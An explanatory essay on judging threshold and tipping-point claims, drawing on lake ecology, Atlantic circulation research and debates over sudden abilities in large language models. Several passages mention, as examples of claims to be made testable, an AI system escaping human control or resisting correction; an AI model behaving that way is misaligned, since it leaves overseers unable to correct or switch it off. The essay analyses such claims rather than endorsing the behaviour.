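# Thresholds, points of no return and falsifiability in claims about AI risk

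## What a threshold claim says, and what would count against it

Artificial intelligence becomes more capable gradually. Developers add computing power and data, test scores rise, and companies hand more work to AI systems. Yet many warnings about AI include a specific limit, such as a level of capability beyond which people could no longer correct a system, an amount of computing power that no one should exceed, or a date after which regulation would come too late. A threshold claim is a statement that places such a limit on a gradual process. Environmental scientists have made threshold claims for decades about lakes, reefs, ice sheets and the climate as a whole, and much of the vocabulary needed to judge such claims about AI comes from their disputes.

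### Three claims about one lake

A shallow lake in its natural state is usually clear, with plants growing under the water. When the farms around it add a little more phosphorus every year, the phosphorus feeds algae, which cloud the water. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the water often stays clear while the phosphorus builds up, then abruptly turns murky, and most of the plants disappear.

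Suppose three people at a public meeting point to the same value on a chart of a lake's phosphorus level. A biologist says, "The lake changes abruptly at this level." An official says, "We must not go above this level." An angler says, "Above this level, we can't reverse the change." Evidence for one claim need not support the others, even though the three people sound as if they agree.

All three relate a control variable to a response. The control variable is the quantity that changes gradually and, according to the claim, drives the risk, such as phosphorus in the lake or warming in climate debates. In debates about AI, it is often the computing power used in training. The response is the outcome that the control variable supposedly affects, such as the clarity of the water, the loss of ice, or an AI system's ability to resist correction.

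The biologist has asserted a system threshold, a value of the control variable at which the response jumps or sharply steepens. If the threshold exists, the lake's clarity would change this way even if nobody had drawn the chart. To support the claim, the biologist needs either measurements of clarity on both sides of the value, from this lake or similar lakes, or an understanding of the mechanism good enough to predict the jump.

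The official has proposed a policy limit, the most that people choose to accept. Measurements can inform that limit but not settle it, because it also depends on how much risk the town will tolerate and what a stricter limit would cost the farms. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) used this distinction in *Planetary Boundaries*, their proposal for global environmental limits. They define thresholds as intrinsic features of a system, and boundaries as values that people set at a "safe" distance from a threshold or, where no threshold is known, from a dangerous level. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, they judged that the zone of uncertainty ran from 350 to 550 parts per million and set the boundary at 350, the cautious end, though someone who accepts all of their science could still choose 400.

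The angler's claim is about a point of no return, the time after which a stated group, with stated means, can no longer prevent a stated outcome. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated the latest year in which governments could begin to act and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C in 2100. Under one scenario for the growth of renewable energy, that year was 2035. Allowing for substantial removal of carbon dioxide from the air towards the end of the century moved it to 2042. Nothing in the atmosphere has to change abruptly in either year, because the date follows from a target temperature, an accepted level of risk and a list of available tools.

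So a point of no return can exist without a system threshold. A system can also cross a threshold and still recover. A lake that has jumped to the murky state can sometimes be restored by removing fish, which help keep it murky by eating the small animals that graze on algae and by stirring up the sediment. In whole-lake experiments that Scheffer and colleagues cite, a large but temporary reduction in fish brought back permanently clear water, provided that the nutrient level was not too high.

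Even people who work on these questions professionally confuse the claims. According to Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, interviews and surveys suggest that many participants in the 2017 climate negotiations confused the agreed temperature targets with climate tipping points. The 1.5 °C target is a policy limit, and Kopp and colleagues found no evidence in a well-known review of climate tipping points that 1.5 °C has any special physical importance. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. A law that applies to every system trained with more than some amount of computing power is not evidence that systems change character at that amount.

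### Four curves

Whether a system threshold exists depends on the shape of the curve that relates the response to the control variable. The simplest curve is a straight line, where each added unit does as much harm as the one before. A straight line has no system threshold, so any cutoff people set on it is a policy limit.

On a steepening curve, each unit does more harm than the last, which may be a good reason to stop early. But a curve that steepens smoothly has no special point. Exponential growth, for example, has the same percentage increase at every step. The "knee" where it seems to turn upwards on a chart misleads people, because it moves when someone stretches the vertical axis. A steepening curve has a threshold only if its slope changes sharply within a narrow range.

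An S-shaped curve does have such a range. The response hardly moves at first, changes fast across a narrow band, and then levels off. "Threshold" is a fair name for the band as long as it is understood to have a width. If the control variable comes back down, the response retraces its path.

The strongest case is a jump with hysteresis, which means that the system does not return to its old state when the control variable returns to the value at which the jump happened. Hysteresis arises when a system has two stable states under the same conditions, and its history determines which one it is in. For example, underwater plants keep lake water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Once the plants are gone, the murky water keeps them from growing back.

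Scheffer and colleagues give a model of this that is small enough to work through:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which clouds the water; a is the inflow of nutrients; b is the rate at which the lake loses them; and the last term is recycling within the lake, which starts up as x approaches h. The exponent p sets how suddenly it starts. Suppose b, r and h all equal 1. With p at 2, the water grows murkier as the inflow rises, fastest in the middle of the range, but it never jumps, and cutting the inflow gradually reverses the damage. With p at 8, the water stays fairly clear until the inflow reaches about 0.66, when x jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. Reducing the inflow to 0.6 then makes little difference, and the water clears only when the inflow drops below about 0.39. A jump is possible only if the steepest slope of the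 recycling term exceeds b, which means that at some level of x, a small increase in x adds more to recycling than to the lake's nutrient losses.

In this model, a lake's present state is also an unreliable guide to how much danger it is in. When the inflow rises from zero to 0.5 in both versions, x is 1.0 in the lake that will never jump and only 0.5 in the lake that soon will, so the lake in more danger is the clearer one.

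A threshold found in one case may not carry over to another, for two reasons. Shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis where deeper ones respond smoothly to the same nutrient, so a jump in one system is weak evidence that another will jump. A shock can also push a system over before the control variable reaches the threshold. On Caribbean reefs, nutrients and overfishing had been putting corals at a disadvantage for years. After a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, sea urchins still grazed down the algae and coral began to recolonise. Then a disease killed most of the urchins and algae rapidly overgrew the reefs, a shift whose date nobody could have predicted from nutrient levels alone.

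### The heap

A sceptic might object that no single step in a gradual process can matter, because each is so small. Philosophers usually credit this argument to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out using grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap. If one grain does not, neither do two; if two do not, neither do three; and so on, so a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, so does one grain fewer, and so on down to a single grain.

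Both directions appear in arguments about AI. The forward version is "No single improvement turns a harmless system into a dangerous one, so no system will ever be dangerous." The backward version starts with "Some future system would be dangerous, and so would one slightly weaker", and repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a pocket calculator is dangerous.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary whose position nobody can know. Others hold that it is true that there is a cut-off, but not true of any particular number that the cut-off lies there. Still others hold that "this is a heap" becomes true by degrees. Most agree that the argument is flawed, and the difference between one grain and a million is real even if the boundary is blurred.

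Gradual processes also create a practical problem. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the example of an unwelcome task that has to be done, although on any given day it makes no difference whether one does it today or tomorrow. People deal with this by setting deadlines. A tax deadline can be useful even though nothing happens to the return at midnight, and showing that cars do not become lethal at exactly the speed limit does not refute the limit. A sharp line through a gradual change can keep people from always allowing one more day or one more small step, but its usefulness is no reason to believe that the system changes abruptly at that point.

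In the lake with hysteresis, the heap argument fails simply because one of its steps is false. At an inflow just below 0.66, a little more phosphorus turns the clear water murky. That is a fact about the lake, whereas most philosophers think the trouble with heaps comes from the word "heap".

### What makes a threshold a tipping point

"Tipping point" blurs these distinctions more often than any other term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined it in its Sixth Assessment Report as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Because the definition says "often", a change can qualify even if it is neither abrupt nor irreversible. An earlier IPCC definition was stricter, requiring the system to stay in its new state even if the pressure on it eased. *Tipping point*,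 a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, dates that definition to 2019.

The term covers three traits. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) defines change as abrupt if it is rapid relative to its driver, self-perpetuating if it would continue after the driver had gone, and irreversible if people would find it difficult or impossible to undo. Self-perpetuation and the closely related trait that Kopp and colleagues call self-amplification come from a feedback like the one between plants and clear water.

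The traits do not always occur together. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but slow on a human time scale. A shallow lake turns murky abruptly but can recover. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice appears to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. Kopp and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name each trait separately. Separately, they make the wider criticism that talk of tipping points is a poor way to move the public to act.

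Experts who met in Paris in November 2025 to prepare for the next assessment also found the IPCC's definition vague. Their proposal, in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), describes a "tipping element" or "tipping system" as a part of the Earth system that, once it crosses a critical threshold, undergoes self-reinforcing change that is abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. The IPCC has not adopted the wording, and the participants noted that "human timescales" still needs a definition. Requiring feedback is still an improvement, because it gives researchers a mechanism to look for.

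### What would count against a threshold

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues offered the recent abrupt retreat of summer sea ice as an example of a threshold. Scientists now generally do not regard summer sea ice as a tipping point, because its area declines in a straight line as the warming influence grows, without the break that the original claim implied.

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some observation that could be made. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of relativity, which implied that light bends towards heavy bodies. Physicists had good reason to think this improbable, and the observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory. Popper thought psychoanalysis was compatible with any human behaviour, and so predicted none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his practical rule: "criteria of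 refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Otherwise a defender can rescue the theory from each failed prediction by adding an assumption.

The common claim that there is a threshold somewhere above the present level fails Popper's test of falsifiability, because after every uneventful increase the threshold may still lie higher. A claim that there is a threshold between two given values is falsifiable, because it would be wrong if no jump occurred between them. The claim that no level will ever produce a jump is also falsifiable, since one jump would refute it, but no number of years without a jump can prove it. People disagree about whether warnings of AI catastrophe pass Popper's test. In practice, as Popper also accepted, one contrary observation seldom settles the question, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault.

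Most careful threshold claims are stated as probabilities, so even a perfect observation usually shifts belief without refuting anything. The likelihood ratio measures this shift. It is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under a rival theory. Suppose one researcher believes that a clear lake will abruptly turn cloudy at a phosphorus level somewhere between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely, while a colleague believes that it will stay clear at any level. The level reaches 100 and the water is still clear. The probability of that outcome was one half under the first theory and one under the second, so the ratio is 1 to 2. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now give the threshold theory a probability of one third. If the water is still clear at 140, that probability falls to one in eleven, and if it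 is still clear above 150, the threshold theory is refuted.

If the first researcher had given a range from 50 to 1,050, clear water at 100 would have counted for almost nothing, because the theory gave it a probability of 95 per cent. Real estimates can be about as loose. A review that Kopp and colleagues discuss put the threshold for collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, anywhere from 1.4 to 8.0 °C of warming. A wide range may accurately reflect what is known, but it also makes the claim harder to test, so a reader should give the claim less credit when the evidence doesn't contradict it.

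### What a complete claim states

The claim "Beyond a certain point, AI will escape human control" may be true, but nobody could check it unless its author supplied the following.

- The control variable, in a form that people can measure. "AI progress" will not do; computing power used in training will. Where nobody can measure the quantity of concern directly, the claim needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, and a reason to trust the proxy.
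- The value, with its uncertainty. The author should add whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. In some climate models the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions. For a system like that there is no exact threshold to discover, and the honest statement is a probability of collapse at each level.
- The response, in terms on which two observers would agree. "Escape human control" could describe a program that ignores an instruction or one that nobody on Earth can switch off.
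- The time scale, both for the change and for any claim that it is irreversible. Several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries leave people room to adapt that the same rise over one century would not.
- Who could still act after the line, and with what means. A company might be unable to recall a system whose data centres a government could still disconnect.
- The observation that would count against the claim, written down before anyone looks, and roughly how much it would count. A policy limit is neither true nor false, but its supporters can still name the finding that would lead them to raise it or lower it.

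## Testing whether a natural system has a threshold

The most direct way to find a threshold is to push a system until it changes abruptly, then reduce the pressure and see whether it recovers. Ecologists can sometimes do this with a lake, but nobody can do it with the Atlantic Ocean, so most searches rely on comparisons between similar systems, past records or models. What these methods can reveal depends on how the abrupt change happens.

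### A jump worked out by hand

One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, a is the control variable, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at x = −1, 0 and 1 when a is 0. The resting points at −1 and 1 are stable. For example, if a disturbance moves x from −1 to −0.9, the right-hand side becomes −0.17 and x falls back. The point at 0 is unstable, because a nudge to 0.1 makes the right-hand side positive and x then rises to 1. The stable points are like the bottoms of two valleys, and the unstable point is like the top of the ridge between them.

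If x starts in the lower valley and a slowly rises, the valley floor moves to higher x and the ridge to lower x. When a is 0.3, the floor is at −0.79 and the ridge at −0.34. They meet at x = −0.58 when a reaches 0.385. For negative x, the lowest value of x − x³ is −0.385, so once a exceeds 0.385, x rises from any negative value. The lower valley has vanished, and x jumps to the only remaining resting point, at about 1.15.

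Reducing a to 0.38 does not bring x back, because the upper valley still exists. It vanishes only when a falls to −0.385, and x then drops to about −1.15. For every value of a in between, the system can rest in either valley, depending on its history. This is the same hysteresis as in the lake. A jump can be hard to distinguish from a steep S-shaped curve while a is rising, but if a then falls and x stays up, a steep curve alone cannot explain the result.

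### Noise, speed and overshoot

In nature, weather and other disturbances keep pushing x at random. A push has to raise x by 1 to carry it over the ridge when a is 0, but only by 0.45 when a is 0.3. Noise-induced tipping is a jump that random disturbances cause before the control variable reaches the threshold, so its timing is random. *Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse* (2024) describes simulations of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) in which the time of collapse depended only on the random fluctuations. One simulated circulation recovered spontaneously around year 200, long after the researchers had switched off the forcing that weakened it.

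A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. Suppose that a stays at 0, but both valleys and the ridge slide downwards together at a steady speed r. If y is the height of x above the moving ridge, then

dy/dt = r + y − y³

This is the original equation with r in place of a. If the slide is slower than 0.385 per unit of time, x follows its valley down. If the slide is faster and lasts long enough, the ridge overtakes x, and x ends up in the other valley even though neither valley disappeared. This is called rate-induced tipping, and its threshold is the speed of the change, not its size.

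Finally, a system can cross a threshold and still return to its original state. Suppose a is 0.3 and x is at rest at −0.79, and a then rises to 0.4, just above the threshold. At first x climbs slowly, and it takes about 14.5 units of time to reach −0.34, the position of the ridge when a is 0.3. If a returns to 0.3 after 10 units, x slides back to where it started. If a returns after 20 units, x continues to the upper valley. A larger overshoot leaves less time to reverse the change. If a rises to 0.8 instead, x reaches −0.34 in about one unit.

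How long a system can stay past its threshold without tipping varies. An ice sheet responds so slowly that it may not tip after a few decades, whereas a shallow lake may withstand only a season or two. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites simulations in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed up to 1,300 years after crossing its threshold. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, sees such delays as a chance to reverse the pressure, but considers their length essentially unpredictable.

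Noise or a rapid change in the control variable can make a system jump, so a jump at some value of that variable does not show that the threshold lies there. A system may also be above its threshold without having jumped.

### A search through 4,601 measurements

Ecologists can test for a threshold by comparing many ecosystems under different amounts of pressure, instead of waiting for one to change abruptly. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues did this in 2020 using 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. These covered 4,601 measured impacts on natural communities from pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and species loss. Each impact was a difference between a disturbed site and an undisturbed one, for instance in the amount of plant matter, and had a numerical value for the strength of the pressure. The team excluded laboratory experiments.

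They looked for three statistical patterns:

- **Change.** The response should differ between low and high pressure. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would gradual damage.
- **Spread.** Results should scatter more widely once the pressure is high enough for some systems to have crossed their thresholds.
- **Clusters.** Results should fall into two separate groups, one for systems in the old state and one for systems in the new.

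Responses changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, but their spread changed significantly in only eight. In three of those eight, the spread grew only at the very highest pressure, and in two it shrank. The other three were consistent with a threshold: the effects of land-use change on mammal numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. None of the 36 showed two clusters of responses.

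When Hillebrand and colleagues put all the data on a common scale, the spread of responses increased only in the top 3.5 per cent of the range of pressures. They called this a "sledgehammer effect", since any system will change completely under enough pressure. Otherwise the damage mostly grew gradually with the pressure, and some responses were large even when the pressure was small. They concluded that environmental managers should stop expecting to find thresholds they can manage by. They also warned that people who expect a threshold will underestimate the harm done below it.

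The team then checked whether their methods could have found thresholds. They generated artificial data from nine scenarios, five of which contained a threshold, and added increasing amounts of random noise. Without noise, the three tests together identified the thresholds in all but the most complicated scenario. With moderate noise, the cluster test failed completely, and the spread test detected thresholds much less well unless all the systems shared the same threshold, which is unlikely. Only the change test still worked well, but it cannot distinguish a threshold from a slope. However, the team also report that the spread test was reliable as long as the noise stayed below half the size of the signal, so it is unclear how many real thresholds it would have missed.

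Steven Lade and colleagues criticized this weakness in a published reply in 2021. They argued that if each ecosystem has its own threshold, pooling the cases blurs them. If 100 lakes turn murky at different phosphorus levels, spread evenly from 50 to 150 units, the share of murky lakes rises in a straight line even though each lake changes abruptly. Data without measurement error would still show two clusters, because each lake is either clear or murky. But if the lakes differ in how cloudy they are at the start and how much they deteriorate, the clusters merge. Lade and colleagues also pointed to direct evidence of abrupt shifts in particular ecosystems, which no pooled analysis can overturn. They added that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even when its position is uncertain, citing experiments in which people sharing a resource avoided crossing one.

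Hillebrand and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted in their original paper that failing to find a threshold does not prove there isn't one. But they argued that if a threshold depends on a complex mixture of pressures and shows up only in nearly noise-free data, any value a manager picks will be arbitrary. They responded similarly to the objection that their experiments were too short, arguing that the claim that thresholds are common becomes untestable if researchers can always blame a missing threshold on a short experiment.

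Lade and colleagues have the better argument about whether thresholds exist, because one lake that changed abruptly disproves the claim that ecosystems only change gradually. But their argument does not show that thresholds are common or that anyone can locate the next one in advance, and the data favour Hillebrand and colleagues on those questions. Much of the confidence that thresholds are widespread comes from models. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of tipping points in ecosystems rely on them, partly because long, good records are rare.

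### What a failed search is worth

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists. The lower the power, the weaker a negative result is as evidence against the effect.

A negative result from a test with low power is almost no evidence against a threshold, however many measurements went into it. If a test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no threshold, it gives a negative result the other 95 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent power, it gives a negative result 20 per cent of the time when a threshold exists, so someone who began by giving the threshold a probability of 50 per cent should lower it to 17 per cent after a negative result. With only 10 per cent power, it gives a negative result 90 per cent of the time when a threshold exists, and the same person should lower the probability only to 49 per cent.

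Low power also makes a positive result weaker evidence of a threshold. The stronger test is 16 times as likely to raise an alarm if a threshold exists as if it does not, while the weaker test is only twice as likely.

Hillebrand and colleagues showed how to estimate a test's statistical power by simulating data that contain a threshold, adding realistic noise and counting how often the test detects the threshold. Anyone who reports finding no threshold, whether in an ecosystem or in a series of AI test scores, can do the same. The simulated threshold has to resemble the one in dispute, because a test that detects large jumps shared by every system may still miss small or scattered ones.

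### One ocean, many simulations

The Atlantic circulation is harder to test, because there is only one and nobody has measured it for long. It carries warm, salty water north, where the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps make the water heavy enough to sink. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes lighter, and the flow weakens further. This feedback makes a tipping point plausible. The review that gave the range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C for the threshold gave a best estimate of 4 °C, with low confidence.

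The wide range might reflect ignorance about where the threshold is, but some simulations suggest that chance also affects whether the circulation shuts down. *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* describes ten runs of one NASA climate model under the same mid-range emissions scenario. After 400 simulated years, the circulation was stable in eight runs and had shut down in two. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to feedbacks in the far North Atlantic, together with chance variations in the movement and melting of sea ice.

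Kopp and colleagues argue that if there were a critical level of outside pressure, identical pressure should always produce the same result, so the split counts against such a level. This goes too far, because ten runs of the worked equation with random noise and a held at 0.3 could split in the same way, even though the lower valley vanishes at exactly 0.385. The split does rule out, at least in this model, a level of emissions that neatly separates the runs that survive from those that collapse.

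A circulation that has shut down may still recover. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025) compares three runs of the same NASA model. In one, the circulation began to recover around 2100, and in another, after 2200. In the third, it stayed weak until 2500, then eventually recovered. A researcher who had stopped the third run in 2500 could easily have recorded the collapse as permanent.

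Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the 4 °C figure in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*. They raised the carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different speeds. When it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming, but at 0.5 parts per million a year the circulation was still strong at 5.5 °C. The real concentration has recently been rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

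In the slow run, the deep ocean had time to change along with the surface, while stronger evaporation and shrinking sea ice made the northern Atlantic saltier. Under faster warming, "the ocean simply can't keep up," Dijkstra said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*. In the fast runs, the surface water became lighter much sooner than the water below, and the sinking stopped.

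This was a proper test because a fixed threshold near 2 °C in the model should have made the slow run collapse too. The same model does have a threshold for fresh water, and the circulation fails when the researchers add about half a million cubic metres per second to the North Atlantic. So it makes little sense to ask whether the circulation has a threshold without naming the control variable.

The exact temperatures may not apply to the real ocean. To correct for a suspected bias, van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic metres of fresh water per second throughout all three runs, which put the simulated circulation close to its limit from the start. That limit is about 65 times the present rate of melting from Greenland. In an earlier experiment with less added water, the circulation recovered under an emissions scenario that had made it collapse when more was added. The team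 also avoid calling the collapse a "tipping point", since the circulation might recover after 2500.

Researchers disagree about whether climate models make the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) too stable or too unstable. For years many suspected that models made it too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, explore the opposite possibility. In the latest generation of models, the deep circulation vanished in every one that ran the highest emissions scenario to 2300, and in at least one model under each of the other scenarios. Yet measurements of the real ocean show no clear decline, and some of these models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases. Without concluding that the models are too unstable, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose checks on each step towards collapse, such as whether the simulated layers of the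 northern ocean match the observed ones.

A line of instruments across the Atlantic has recorded the circulation continuously only since 2004, and Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks estimate that detecting a climate trend takes 30 to 70 years of data. The record so far therefore has little power to reveal a decline, and the lack of a clear one is not good evidence that the circulation is safe.

### Warning signs and predicted dates

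Some researchers try to detect an approaching threshold from the way a system fluctuates. In the worked equation, the lower valley becomes flatter as a rises, and small disturbances take longer to fade. A disturbance shrinks by half in 0.35 units of time when a is 0, 0.8 units when a is 0.3, and 3.7 units when a is 0.38. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. Under constant random pushes, it lets x wander further from its resting point, so the variance of x rises. Each value of x also resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation.

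Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used these signs to predict a date for the collapse. Direct measurements did not go back far enough, so they used the surface temperature of the sea south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy, adjusted for global warming. Both variance and autocorrelation had risen above their normal range by about 1970. They then fitted an equation for a valley and a ridge that are about to merge, assuming that the control variable had moved towards its threshold at a constant rate since 1924, the starting year that best fitted the data. They estimated that it would reach the threshold in 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

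That interval assumes that the equation, the straight line and the proxy are all right. To remove the effect of global warming from the proxy, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the change in the world's average sea temperature, because this best matched other estimates of the circulation. When they subtracted it only once, as earlier researchers had done, the predicted date moved to 2123, outside the original interval. They also acknowledged that other mechanisms might be at work and that the collapse might be only partial.

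Critics doubt the method as well as the date. Fluctuations can show a trend when no threshold is approaching, for example because of slow natural variation or a change in the outside influences on the ocean. According to Lohmann, in several models the strength of the circulation shows no warning signs before it collapses, so even a good proxy for that strength may be the wrong thing to measure. Someone who can choose the place and the variable will usually find a warning somewhere. Researchers who searched one simulated collapse for places where fluctuations grew found about as many where they shrank.

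Fast change also makes the warning signs less reliable, so their absence is little reassurance. The theory assumes that the system stays close to its resting point while conditions slowly change, but greenhouse gases are accumulating quickly compared with the pace of the deep ocean. Lohmann shows that under fast change the signs may appear only long after the system has passed the threshold. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks report that the latest models show no critical slowing down of the circulation in their simulations of the past, although the circulation collapses in many of the same models when researchers run them on to 2300.

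Even a genuine warning signal might not show what will happen. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model in which water stops sinking in two regions, one after the other. Different measurements gave different trends as each tipping point approached, which made it hard to predict when a collapse would happen or whether it would affect the whole circulation.

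The length of the record also matters. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used covers 150 years.

One alternative is to watch the feedback itself. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded that the circulation was on its way to tipping. This signal has a clearer link to a cause than a rise in variance does. But in their 2026 paper with Börner, van Westen and Dijkstra caution that this measure is a reliable guide to stability only when conditions change slowly, and today's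 conditions do not.

*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies machine learning to temperature and salinity in the North Atlantic, and warns that noise could make a collapse happen sooner. The modern circulation has never collapsed, so nobody can check such a method against past collapses of it. Success on simulated collapses is useful evidence only if the simulations tip for the same reasons as the ocean would.

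In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. The participants also agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could make it tip.

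## Testing whether AI progress has a threshold

AI companies can train models of different sizes and give them all the same test, so researchers have been able to look directly for a size at which models suddenly gain new abilities. Climate scientists can't rerun the Atlantic Ocean with different amounts of carbon dioxide. Some researchers expect AI progress to speed itself up once AI systems do the research. In the simplest theory, this depends on whether one number is above or below 1, and that threshold is harder to observe than one in model size.

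### Sudden abilities

Large language models learn to predict text, and their predictions improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data. But their scores on a particular task can stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that simply extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among its examples, and the review *Emergence* (2025) reports that Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities in an appendix.

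If they were right, testing current models would give poor protection against future ones, because a dangerous ability could be missing from every existing model and present in the next one.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On the same answers from the same models, a score that counts only perfect answers can jump, while a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly. Some jumps also disappeared with better statistics. They concluded that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models".

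### Ten correct steps

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰. A model that gets 80 per cent of steps right finishes 11 per cent of its tasks. At 90 per cent it finishes 35 per cent, at 95 per cent it finishes 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 99 per cent, an increase of less than a quarter, therefore multiplies the share of finished tasks by more than eight.

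A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model that gets 60 per cent of steps right finishes about 6 tasks in 1,000, so it will score zero on most 100-task tests. A researcher who saw a zero would probably record the ability as absent, though the model gets most steps right.

The scale of a chart can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Researchers usually plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis is a tenfold increase. Suppose a score is proportional to computing power, so that 1 unit gives 1 per cent, 10 units give 10 per cent and 100 units give 100 per cent. These scores form a straight line on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale the line stays almost flat and then rises steeply.

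This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they are sudden. Someone who had measured p in small models could have predicted when larger models would start to finish the task, but only if they knew in advance which task mattered and what its steps were. That is much easier to know for a school arithmetic problem than for a new kind of cyberattack.

### What later work concluded

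Some jumps in ability remain when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They found that abilities appeared once the loss fell to a certain level, and that the change remained under smoother scoring. They call that level a tipping point, though "system threshold" would be more exact, because a jump in ability does not need feedback to sustain it.

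As with the Atlantic circulation, whether there is a threshold may depend on the control variable. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less, so an ability could have a threshold in loss but not in size. Du and colleagues also proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. This definition does not require a jump, since an ability that improved gradually from useless to reliable would qualify.

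*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in their instructions, and further training makes them better at following those instructions. Together, these gradual improvements could look like a new ability. The paper also notes that some studies call an ability emergent only because nobody trained the model for it, which doesn't show that it appeared suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too, so such changes may not require a large model.

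Researchers have not settled the dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still has a section on whether emergent abilities really exist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes their suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of a jump inside the model, because gradual improvement would often produce the same jump in the score. The evidence is much stronger if the jump appears in a large test under several scores that give partial credit.

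### When only the finished task counts

In many situations, completing only part of a task achieves nothing. A burglar who opens nine of the ten locks on a vault steals nothing, and a cyberattack that needs ten correct steps may achieve nothing with nine. For anyone worried about the theft or the attack, the outcome that matters is whether the whole task is completed, and the curve for that outcome really is steep.

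Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves a model's error rate. A model that starts by getting 40 per cent of its steps wrong finishes 0.6 per cent of ten-step tasks. After one tenfold increase it finishes 11 per cent, and after the next three it finishes 35, 60 and 78 per cent. These figures form part of an S-shaped curve, and the rise from almost nothing to 60 per cent takes a thousandfold increase in computing power.

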